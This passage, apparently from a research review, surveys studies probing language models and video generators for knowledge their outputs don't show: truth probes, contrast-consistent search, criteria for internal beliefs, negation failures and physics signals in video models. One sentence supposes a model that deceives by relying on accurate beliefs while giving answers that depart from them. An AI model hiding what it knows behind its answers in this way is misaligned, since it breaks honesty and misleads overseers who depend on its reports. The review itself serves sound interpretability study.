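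Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. The probes' confidence matched how often they were right, while the models' confidence did so reasonably well only on SciQ. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions with 95% confidence and gets 50 right, while a probe answers them with 55% confidence and gets 55 right. The probe is more accurate because it has picked up a weak signal and given it the right weight, not because it has uncovered facts that the model failed to report.

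To make the comparison fairer, the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correctly answered questions and tested it again. The fine-tuned model beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. In a talk also titled *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper (2023) attributes the probe's lead to its many training examples. He adds that, in experiments the paper leaves out, a probe trained for consistency instead of on labels also lost to a fine-tuned model.

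This control shows that reading the activations has no special advantage over training the output. The original model may still have had the information, and a little fine-tuning may have trained it to output what it already had. The combined method's success on SciQ also shows that the model's answers contained information the probe missed, so neither the answers nor the probe can be taken as the model's real opinion.

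### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make a stronger case for hidden knowledge by examining how a model ranks many possible answers to one question. They define its knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score. They calculate this share using scores based on the model's output probabilities, then using scores from a probe. If the probe ranks the answers better than any score based on outputs, the model has hidden knowledge.

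The study used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and added the right answer if it was missing. The table shows Gemma's scores for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58.

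| Candidate answer | Correct? | Chance that Gemma generates it | Chance of "true" when Gemma checks it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

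Gemma contradicts itself by giving both Volvo and BMW a probability above 0.9 of having made the same bus, although its activations contain enough information to rank both Volvo answers first.

The probe ranked answers better than any of the output scores for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its lead over the best output score averaged 40% in relative terms, equivalent, for example, to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The lead was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama did much better at checking proposed answers than at generating them. For 7.2% of the questions, the model produced no right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, but the probe still ranked the right answers above every wrong one.

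General uncertainty is a weaker explanation for these rankings than for the results of Liu and colleagues, because the probe has to pick out the right answer among wrong ones that are also plausible to the model. But the probe had again learned from labelled examples, here drawn from about 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, while the output scores involved no training. It could have learned useful shortcuts, such as favouring a company whose name appears in the question. The ranking also ignores how close the scores are. Gemma's "perfect" knowledge of the bus depends partly on a score of 0.080 for Volvo against 0.065 for BMW Group.

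The probe was much less effective at choosing answers. The three models averaged 21.2% accuracy when they generated the most probable word at each step, and 23.7% when the probe chose from the 1,000 samples. At least one sample was right for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe chose a wrong answer for nearly half of the questions it could have gotten right. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the right answers that the models had failed to generate.

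Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question and did not check whether related facts agreed. Their results are evidence of alignment failure for some individual facts, but they don't show that a coherent picture lies behind a model's contradictory answers.

A newer paper, *Structured but Silent* (2026), applies the same kind of comparison to a more complex judgment about which outside capabilities a model would need to handle a user's request. It probes the activations of four models at the end of the prompt, before they generate anything, and compares the results with the models' stated classifications on three yes-or-no categories. A probe at that point can't simply detect an answer the model has already written. However, if the model reasons before it answers, a difference between the probe's result and the stated classification may only mean that the model changed its answer while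 reasoning.

### Using consistency to find knowledge

Truth probes depend on labels, and people can label only what they know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed replacing the labels with a self-consistency requirement. If a model represents truth internally, that representation should give opposite values to a statement and its negation. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's activations that does this.

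The researchers turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They record the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then converts the activations into two probabilities, p(yes) and p(no), and training minimises the average of

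[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. By itself, it would allow the probe to assign 0.5 to every statement. The second term rules this out by penalising the smaller probability unless it is near zero. A probe that assigned zero to every statement would satisfy the second term alone, so both terms are needed.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Total |
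|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), and chooses "yes" if the average is above 0.5. A probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets them all right, so the loss doesn't show which side of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They point out that conjunctions could identify the "true" side without labels, since "A and B" is true only when both parts are, which breaks the symmetry between true and false.

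Across ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the models' ordinary answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Shifting the threshold so that each model gave both answers equally often raised the accuracy of its ordinary answers to 67.2%. About half of the method's advantage therefore came from a fixed bias in the ordinary answers, which adjusting one threshold per task could correct.

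Better evidence for a hidden answer comes from trying to mislead the models with prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. Most models' accuracy barely fell, but UnifiedQA's dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on UnifiedQA's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompts changed the model's answers without removing the information needed for better ones.

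### Features that are consistent but not true

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, object that the loss does not single out knowledge. They prove that for any yes-or-no property of questions, some probe with zero loss detects that property. For example, a probe could assign p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 to questions that begin with the letter A, and p(yes) = 0 and p(no) = 1 to all others. These probabilities always add up to 1 and are never near one half, so the loss is zero, but they only indicate whether the question begins with A.

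The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They made contrast pairs by labelling film reviews "positive" and "negative", and added "Banana" to half of the reviews and "Shed" to the other half. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same probability, which the loss penalises. But a probe can avoid this penalty by giving a high probability to "positive" when the review contains "Banana" and to "negative" when it contains "Shed". In many of the 50 training runs, contrast-consistent search learned to separate the two words perfectly, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

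In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on each film review. The probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the training runs produced probes that matched her wrong answers for companies while doing well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues don't know whether the probes tracked Alice's opinion as such. In the film-review version, a probe could instead have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the label.

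They also compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the contrast pairs differ most and ignores consistency. The two gave similar answers, and in the original experiments principal component analysis was about 97–98% as effective. The method's effectiveness seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency loss.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features in a model behave like truth. If there were only a few, researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. But representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict the internet text it is trained on, and each of these sets of beliefs would be roughly consistent.

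Another reply is that better methods could screen out distractions or add further laws of logic. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts that the most prominent feature left after subtracting the averages may not be knowledge, and proposes a new way of normalising the activations. Farquhar and colleagues expect improved methods to avoid crude distractions such as "Banana", but think the beliefs of simulated characters will remain a problem, because those beliefs can obey any law of logic that the model's own knowledge obeys. This seems right for methods that use consistency alone. To distinguish the model's view from Alice's, researchers need other evidence, such as which view the model relies on when Alice is irrelevant.

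### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about things the model ought to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. Coherence requires the state to treat a statement and its negation as opposites, give the same value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and extend to combinations such as "A and B". Uniformity requires one way of reading the state to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state, together with other information, to decide what to output.

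A probe can read a state that the model doesn't use. Such a state can meet the first three criteria but fail the fourth. For example, a network might compute whether a statement is true as a by-product, without any later layer using the result. Truth probes and contrast-consistent search can't detect this, because they only read activations.

Testing whether a model uses an internal state requires intervening on that state. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The experimenter pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the supposed truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found something that plays no part in the choice.

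Such tests are harder for truth than for grammar. If an experimenter changes the internal code of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But changing a belief has no single expected effect, because the effect depends on what the model is using the belief for. A model trying to deceive someone would rely on accurate beliefs just as an honest model would, but changing a belief would shift their answers in opposite directions.

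The criterion of use also matters when a model gives a wrong answer but the right one can be decoded from its internal state. The model didn't rely on the right answer for that output, or the output would have been right. To show that the right answer is a belief, an experimenter therefore has to find other outputs that depend on it. For example, changing Gemma's internal record of who makes the B58 should change its answers about the country where the bus was built. If it doesn't, the record is decodable but isn't a belief by these criteria.

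### Probes that fail on negated statements

If a model has one stored answer about where Paris is, a probe that accepts "Paris is in France" should reject "Paris is not in France". Herrmann and Levinstein tested truth probes from an earlier study that used no negated statements in training. When they added negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

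Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that such failures depend on the layer. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Each probe's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 because they rated the false statement higher in nearly every pair. The probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

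The probes on early layers behave like a probe that only detects whether a city and a country belong together, which would accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The model apparently retrieves the association first and processes "not" later. If a probe on an early layer fails on negation, that is therefore weak evidence that the whole model lacks a coherent answer.

The evidence against a single truth direction is stronger for statements that require calculation. For sums, and for statements about how many of five or six cities are in a given country, probes could read truth only in later layers. Probes trained on simple facts also worked much less well on statements that took several steps to check. Telling the model to assess whether each statement was correct changed the truth directions and could improve transfer to factual statements. Because the signal depends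 on the instruction, it looks more like the result of a computation the model performs on demand than a label it attaches to every statement it reads.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined published probes by comparing them with classifiers given only the wording of the statements. One probe was trained on statements that one thing is larger than another and tested on statements that one thing is smaller than another. It scored 0.07 for a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 for one with 70 billion, where guessing scores 0.5. The wording-only classifier scored 0.00. The probe for the smaller model had probably learned to detect whether the first item was larger, which gives the wrong answer whenever the statement contains "smaller".

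When the training set included both kinds of comparison, however, the probes of both models scored 0.97 on a different subject, translations between Spanish and English, while the wording classifier scored 0.49. The 13-billion-parameter model therefore had a signal that worked for both comparisons and translations, but the probe found it only when the training set ruled out the easier solution. When a probe fails to transfer, the model may still have a more general signal that the probe did not learn.

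Differences between models also matter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests the hypothesis that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, using six topics and models ranging from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. Poulis and colleagues report that its probes transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to harder sets of questions. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* counts any score above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low threshold for judging answers coherent.

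### One number behind sixteen answers

A model's behaviour can also provide evidence that it uses one state for many answers. Smolin and Wilder asked models for 16 outputs about each of 500 cases in three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, which player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. The outputs included probabilities, bets and decisions with stated penalties for each kind of error.

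The researchers inferred a single number for each case from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, this number put 80% to 95% of pairs of the remaining outputs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. It also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. The method still predicted well on a type of decision or a subject that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. The probabilities that capable models stated were also fairly good measures of the inferred number, which is hard to reconcile with a large, general gap between what these models hold internally and what they report.

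In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then continued from that point several times and measured its inferred belief each time. The model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned. A probe that reads a model's activations at the end of the prompt may therefore correctly detect an early estimate that the model later revises. If so, the difference between the probe's reading and the model's answer would be neither confabulation nor deception.

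These results are evidence about use, but not about most of what coherence requires. Each inferred number concerns one uncertain fact, so the test doesn't check whether a model's estimate for kidney disease agrees with its estimates for the possible causes. The number also may not correspond to any single state in the activations. Separate mechanisms could produce the probabilities and the decisions, and one number would still predict both if the mechanisms responded in the same way to a patient's age and medical history. An intervention could distinguish these possibilities. If all sixteen outputs depend on one internal estimate, changing that estimate should change them all.

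## Looking inside video models

In February 2024, OpenAI introduced its video generator Sora and described such models as world simulators. In *Sora’s Surreal Physics*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, pointed to a clip in which a man in a tan shirt walks behind a man in a blue shirt and disappears. In another clip, wolf pups appear and vanish. Marcus then contrasted Sora with a physics engine in *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*. A physics engine keeps a list of objects, calculates where each will be next, and draws the view. It doesn't lose an object that passes behind another, because the object stays on the list. Marcus concluded that Sora "knows only about pixels and image spaces, not objects". After OpenAI released a new version, he cited a reviewer who had found much the same errors, in *sora still appears to have trouble*.

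The philosopher Raphaël Millière replied that behaviour alone cannot settle what Sora represents. The man in the tan shirt might disappear because Sora has no representation of him as an object, which would be a representation failure. Or Sora might represent him as hidden behind the other man but fail to draw him when he should reappear, which would be an alignment failure. Sora's parameters were not public, so outside researchers couldn't check which had happened.

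Marcus also said that Sora is not a reliable guide to how the world works. Later evidence supports this claim, which is about Sora's output. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, tested Sora and five other generators on subjects such as fluids, optics and magnetism, and found that their understanding of physics was severely limited. The claim that a generator has no objects is instead about its internal states, and researchers have since tested claims of this kind on open models, whose activations anyone can record.

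### Running a generator backwards

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) used clips of possible and impossible events from two existing collections, IntPhys and InfLevel. In an impossible clip, an object may vanish behind a screen, change shape while out of sight, or pass through something solid.

A generator normally produces activations only for the clip it is making, and a prompt can't make it reproduce a particular clip exactly. The researchers therefore ran the generation process backwards, from a finished clip to the noise it could have started from. The generators they studied work on a compressed version of a video, which a separate network called an autoencoder produces and later turns back into pictures. If z(k) is the compressed clip at step k, t(k) is the time at that step, and v is the rate of change that the model predicts, one step of generation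 is

z(k+1) = z(k) + Δt × v(z(k), t(k)),

and the researchers reversed it with

z(k) ≈ z(k+1) − Δt × v(z(k+1), t(k+1)).

The reversal is approximate because an exact one would need the model's prediction at z(k), the state the researchers were trying to find. They instead used the prediction at the state they already had, and the resulting error shrinks in proportion to the step size. When they took 100 steps back and then ran the model forwards, they recovered the original clip with only minor flaws.

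At each step, they recorded the output of every transformer block (one of the 28 to 30 similar units that process the clip in turn) and averaged it over all positions in the clip. They then trained a linear probe on each block to separate possible clips from impossible ones. For comparison, they probed two families of encoders, which turn videos into features but don't generate video. V-JEPA 2 was trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE was trained to reconstruct the hidden parts themselves.

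At the halfway point between noise and clip, the probes classified 81.27% of clips correctly from the activations of WAN-1.3B, a small open generator, and 71.36% from those of V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. Both figures are averages across each model's blocks. All three generators beat all four encoders on this measure, and WAN's best block reached 88.90%. A probe trained on the compressed clips, before they entered the transformer, scored 50%, which is chance.

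Despite the chance result, the compressed clip must contain the information in some form, because the autoencoder can turn it back into a video in which anyone can see the object vanish. The transformer therefore makes the information much easier to read, although nobody trained it to separate possible events from impossible ones.

The generators' lead is less certain. Averaging over blocks penalises a model whose information is concentrated in a few of them. Generators and encoders also scored about the same on IntPhys 2, a harder collection with realistic scenes and moving cameras, where every model scored between roughly 55% and 68%.

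Esmati and colleagues suggest that WAN did best on the first two collections because its activations are the narrowest, with 1,536 numbers per position, compared with 1,920 for CogVideoX and 2,048 for LTX. WAN may therefore have less room for fine texture and keep mostly the layout and motion of the scene. They treat this explanation as suggestive because it rests on three models. LTX, the widest, did best on IntPhys 2, which counts against the explanation.

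### Readable blocks and influential blocks

The researchers also damaged WAN's blocks one at a time. For each of 180 possible scenes, they generated a video while adding random noise to one block's output at every step. The noise was half the size of the output's variation. They then ran the damaged video backwards, probed it again, and measured how much higher the probe scored it for impossibility than an undamaged version.

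In WAN, plausibility was easiest to read at block 22 of 30, but damaging blocks 0 to 8 did the most harm, especially around blocks 3 to 5. CogVideoX also had its most readable block late and its most harmful damage early. In LTX, plausibility was easiest to read at block 17 of 28, but damaging early and late blocks did more harm than damaging the middle ones. Esmati and colleagues infer that the models establish physical structure early and carry it forward until it becomes easy to read.

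Another reason for the pattern is that noise in an early block passes through every later one, so it can do more harm whatever the early block computes. The noise also disrupts everything in the block, including colours and shapes, and the probe may rate a badly drawn video as impossible for reasons unrelated to physics. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the signal that the probe reads. A more direct test would shift block 22's activations along the probe's direction and check whether objects began to vanish.

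### Why the rankings disagree

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) probed the same families of encoders and a larger version of LTX on IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), a set of pairs of similar-looking videos that require opposite answers.

IntPhys 2 groups its clips in fours, two possible and two impossible, and a group counts as correct only if the probe rates both possible clips above both impossible ones. Random ratings would do this one time in six. For MVP, the probe has to classify both videos in a pair correctly, which random guesses would do a quarter of the time.

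The table gives each model's best result with two kinds of probe. The linear probe receives one average over the whole clip. The attentive probe is a small transformer that takes in every position and can compare different moments.

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
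| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6% | 58.8% | 43.2% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

With the attentive probe, V-JEPA leads on MVP, VideoMAE leads on IntPhys 2, and the generator comes last on both. With the linear probe, the generator leads on MVP and comes second on IntPhys 2. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from the choice of probe, because Esmati and colleagues used only linear probes. Small samples add to the uncertainty. The IntPhys 2 test set has only 51 groups of clips, and VideoMAE leads V-JEPA 2 by about four groups.

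A high score with the attentive probe is also harder to interpret. This probe can compare a frame in which a ball rolls behind a screen with a later frame in which the ball is missing. The probe itself may therefore detect the impossible event, even if the model's features record only what is visible in each frame. V-JEPA's rise from 47.5% to 95.0% on MVP could be partly due to the probe's computation.

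Both teams could read information about plausibility from a video generator, and they disagree mainly about how much easier or harder it is for a probe to extract than from an encoder. Neither ranking is therefore evidence for representation failure over alignment failure, or the reverse.

### Measuring speed and gravity

A probe that separates possible clips from impossible ones might detect some oddity in how the impossible clips were made. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* by using only possible motion and training their probes to measure physical quantities.

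The researchers used a physics simulator to make 200 videos for each of three scenarios: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball flying through the air. They compressed each video, added a chosen amount of noise, and ran it through a generator for a single step. The generator also received a clean first frame and an empty prompt. The generators were Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion), and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion).

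The table shows the R² of linear probes on videos they had not seen, when the signal and the noise were equally strong. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. In each cell, the first number is for probes that read the noisy input and the clean first frame, and the second is for probes that read the generator's activations.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
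|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the rolling ball | 0.84 → 0.98 | 0.85 → 0.98 | 0.78 → 0.91 |
| Gravity | 0.27 → 0.92 | 0.21 → 0.90 | 0.30 → 0.61 |
| Launch angle | 0.26 → 0.95 | 0.34 → 0.92 | 0.18 → 0.83 |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.50 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.76 | 0.59 → 0.58 |
| Angle at which two balls approach | −0.05 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.33 | 0.05 → 0.03 |

Gravity is the most informative case because no single frame shows it. The model has to compare the ball's position at several moments to find how quickly its path bends. The probe could recover little about gravity from the input, even when the input contained hardly any noise, so the generator must be mostly responsible for extracting gravity from the clip.

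The information was concentrated around the ball. The generators divide a clip into tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture over a few frames. Kneifl and colleagues averaged only the tokens in a disc around the ball, 1% to 2% of the total. For gravity in Wan, this gave an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.13 when they averaged all tokens. A disc of the same size on the opposite side of the picture was much less informative, even when it mirrored the ball's motion. The researchers conclude that the model combines information from the whole clip and stores the result at the object.

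This is evidence against Marcus's claim that video generators have only pixels, at least for these three models and scenes this simple. Like a physics engine, the generator keeps an object's speed with the object, but it has no explicit list of objects. A simulated ball in plain view is also easier to track than a man walking behind another man.

Most probes also worked when the scene changed, after being recalibrated. The researchers tried a checkerboard floor, a soda can in place of the ball, a different camera angle and five colliding balls instead of two. Without recalibration, the probes often did worse than guessing the average, but their predictions still tended to rise and fall with the true values. The typical correlation was 0.90. The researchers then used ten videos from the new scene to adjust each probe's scale and offset. This brought the median R² to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for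 CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora. Open-Sora's activations may therefore contain something more specific to each scene, although its speed readings looked almost as good as the others' on the original videos.

The study also casts doubt on part of Esmati and colleagues' interpretation. When they traced a clip back to noise in 20 steps instead of 100, WAN still reproduced it with only a mild loss of quality, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. They concluded that the physical information depends on following the model's exact path from noise to video. Kneifl and colleagues read speed and gravity accurately without following that path, by adding random noise to their clips instead. A simpler explanation is that coarse backward steps produce states unlike any the model met in training, while clips with random noise are what it trained on. The two studies measured different things,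 so this remains a guess.

### Making a ball roll the other way

To test whether a generator uses such information, Kneifl and colleagues tried to make a rolling ball go the other way. They chose starting noise from which the ball rolled left, then generated the video again from the same noise while pushing the activations towards "right" along the direction their probe had learned. They pushed only during the early, noisiest part of generation. If the ball now rolled right, the push must have caused the change.

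The push made the ball roll right in all three models, though least reliably in Open-Sora. It worked more often than a prompt stating that the ball rolls right, which succeeded 30% of the time for Wan, 4% for Open-Sora and 1.7% for CogVideoX. Pushing towards "left" never turned a ball to the right, but this is a fairly weak control because the ball was already rolling left. A push in an unrelated direction would better test whether general disturbance caused the change.

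The push worked, so the direction affects what the model draws, but this doesn't show that the model stores "rolling right" as a property of the ball and calculates the ball's path from it. The push required a separate vector for every token in the clip, and a single vector applied to all tokens failed. A set of vectors covering every place and moment could roughly specify where the ball should be in each frame. The model would then draw the ball there without needing an internal record of its velocity.

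A collision could distinguish these possibilities. If the model works from each ball's velocity, reversing one ball should also change when and where it hits the other, and how both move afterwards. If the push only redraws one ball's path, the second ball might recoil from a collision that no longer happens. Kneifl and colleagues steered only the direction of a single rolling ball. They couldn't steer other quantities because only pooled probes read those well, and pooled probes failed when used for steering.

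### Recognising a possible event and producing one

The subtitle of Esmati and colleagues' paper says that video diffusion models "know more than they show". For that to be true, a model would have to contain the right prediction while generating the wrong one. The evidence doesn't establish this, because in both studies the model received a finished clip.

A model can recognise that a ball has vanished behind a screen by comparing the frames before and after, but to generate the clip, it has to bring the ball out on the other side at the right moment. In the collision videos, a probe could partly read a ball's speed after the collision from tokens that covered the time before it. In Wan, this worked 80% as well as reading the speed from the later tokens. This may not be prediction, because every token in these models can draw on the entire clip, including the ending.

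The gravity result has the same limit. The simulated gravity ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 metres per second squared, less than 3% of the Earth's. A model that predicted the usual rate of fall for every clip would have an R² of zero. The high scores therefore show that the generators measured the ball's acceleration in each clip, but not whether they would make a ball accelerate steadily in a video of their own.

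This advantage persists under noise. In Wan and CogVideoX, probes could read the rolling ball's motion from the activations even when the noise was 10,000 times as strong as the signal and a probe on the input learned nothing. However, the noisy input still contained a faint trace of a correct video, which a generator doesn't have when it makes a new video.

The evidence of prediction is better for V-JEPA. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* describes an earlier test that used V-JEPA's prediction error as a measure of surprise. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that a version with only 115 million parameters scored over 85% on such tests. The model's prediction error separated possible events from impossible ones, whereas the probes on generators had to learn that distinction from labels.

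Neither Esmati nor Kneifl probed a generator while it was making a mistake of its own. Probing one while it draws a ball that hangs in the air would be the equivalent of the language-model studies. It would be good evidence of an alignment failure if the probe rated the unfinished video as impossible, but if it rated the video as normal, the error would probably be in the world model itself. Kneifl and colleagues mention a project closer to this test, which uses probes to discard implausible candidates early in generation.

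Reading quantities separately also can't show whether they are consistent with each other. Kneifl and colleagues point out that their probes read physical states and do not test whether the laws linking those states hold inside the model. For example, total momentum stays constant in a collision without outside forces. If a generated collision broke this law, researchers could read each ball's momentum from the activations before and after impact and add them up. A constant total would suggest that the model's internal state was coherent and the error arose in rendering, while a total that changed as it did in the video would suggest a representation failure.

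### How a ball comes to stop in mid-air

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, studied a generator's own failures. They prompted the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 for a video of a basketball falling onto a wooden floor and bouncing several times. One starting noise gave a believable video, but with three others, the ball bounced in mid-air, floated or suddenly froze.

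To follow how the ball's path forms, researchers recorded which parts of each frame the model's attention connected to the word "basketball". After the first of 50 steps, the pattern looked random. By the third step, each frame had several candidate positions for the ball, and by about the fifth, only one position per frame remained. Later steps filled in the details.

Only some of the model's attention heads controlled this process. Heads are the units within an attention layer that pass information between positions. When the researchers switched off a small group of heads, the ball's path collapsed. Other heads also carried clearly decodable information about the path, but switching them off left the path almost unchanged.

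Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the model fixing the ball's position in some frames earlier than in others. Because of how the model encodes position, attention between two positions is stronger when they are close together in the picture. Once the model has fixed the ball's position in one frame, that frame therefore strengthens nearby positions in other frames.

In the video where the ball froze, a low position for the ball was ahead of a high one in frame 14 at the second step. By the third step, frame 10 had settled on a high position. This strengthened the high position in frame 14, which overtook the low one by 0.33 to 0.21 on the researchers' measure of agreement between frames. The frames were then consistent with each other, but they showed a ball that had stopped in the air.

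The proposed remedy weakens the preference for nearby places during the first five steps. Without retraining, this raised the share of videos with acceptable physics from 29.5% to 39.9% on VideoPhy, a benchmark with 343 prompts. The gain supports the explanation, though not in every detail. If the fault lies mainly in how the model places moving solid objects, the remedy should help most in scenes where solids interact, but these improved by 8.1 percentage points, hardly more than the 7.2 points for scenes containing only fluids. The researchers also had to search for a suitable strength for the remedy, so tuning may account for some of the gain.

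An improvement without retraining shows that the model's existing parameters can produce better physics than its usual output. That is evidence of an alignment failure, but the first few steps look more like a representation failure. In those steps, the low position was only one of several candidates, and the leading candidate kept changing. The model did not yet have one complete path for the ball that later steps could spoil.

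Rewriting the prompts helped even more than changing the attention, and raised the VideoPhy score to 44.3%. A language model rewrote the prompts and may have supplied the physics by describing what should happen, so the gain may not be further evidence that the video model has knowledge it doesn't normally use. If a prompt describes a lower second bounce and the video model draws one, that doesn't show the model could have predicted the bounce. Li and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the video model following its instructions better.

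## What changes when models are trained differently

Li and colleagues improved a video generator's physics without retraining it, so its existing parameters could already produce better videos than it usually generates. Retraining can give similar but weaker evidence. If a little training that supplies no new facts removes a contradiction, the model probably already had the information. It probably lacked the information if the contradiction disappears only when training adds new data or another model's features.

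### Agreement that carries over

Suppose a model is asked which of two towns is farther north, for many pairs drawn from twenty towns, and some of its answers form cycles, such as A north of B, B north of C, and C north of A. Researchers then train it with a penalty for every cycle, without telling it which answers are true, and the cycles disappear. The model may now be answering from latitudes it had already stored, or it may have learned to name whichever town comes first in the alphabet, because alphabetical order contains no cycles either.

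Testing the model on new towns wouldn't expose this trick, since the model could sort those alphabetically too. The researchers need to test a relation that they left out of training, such as each town's latitude or the direction from one town to another. If the model's latitudes now fit its comparisons, both probably come from the same state. The researchers can also check whether the new order is close to the true one. If it is, the model must have had the knowledge before this training, because a penalty for cycles contains no geographic information.

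In two experiments described earlier, the trained models failed this kind of test. Teaching multimodal models to call a microwave a rice cooker hardly changed the pictures they generated. When a model was trained to stick to its secret choice in a guessing game, its answers were still contradictory.

### Calibration before and after post-training

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) notes that models that have only been pre-trained are well calibrated in their next-token predictions, because pre-training rewards calibration. Post-training can undo this calibration. OpenAI found in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the pre-trained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was much worse after post-training.

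A loss of calibration can also create contradictions. Take the four coherent probabilities from the careful-source example, 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.78, where the last is the direct answer about the claim. Suppose post-training makes the model overconfident by tripling all its log-odds. The four probabilities become about 0.93, 0.999, 0.5 and 0.98. The first three now imply 0.96 for the claim, so the direct answer is too high by 0.56 in log-odds. A negation check would miss the problem, because the probabilities of the claim and its opposite still add up to 1. This is an alignment failure, since dividing all the log-odds by three would restore the original coherent probabilities.

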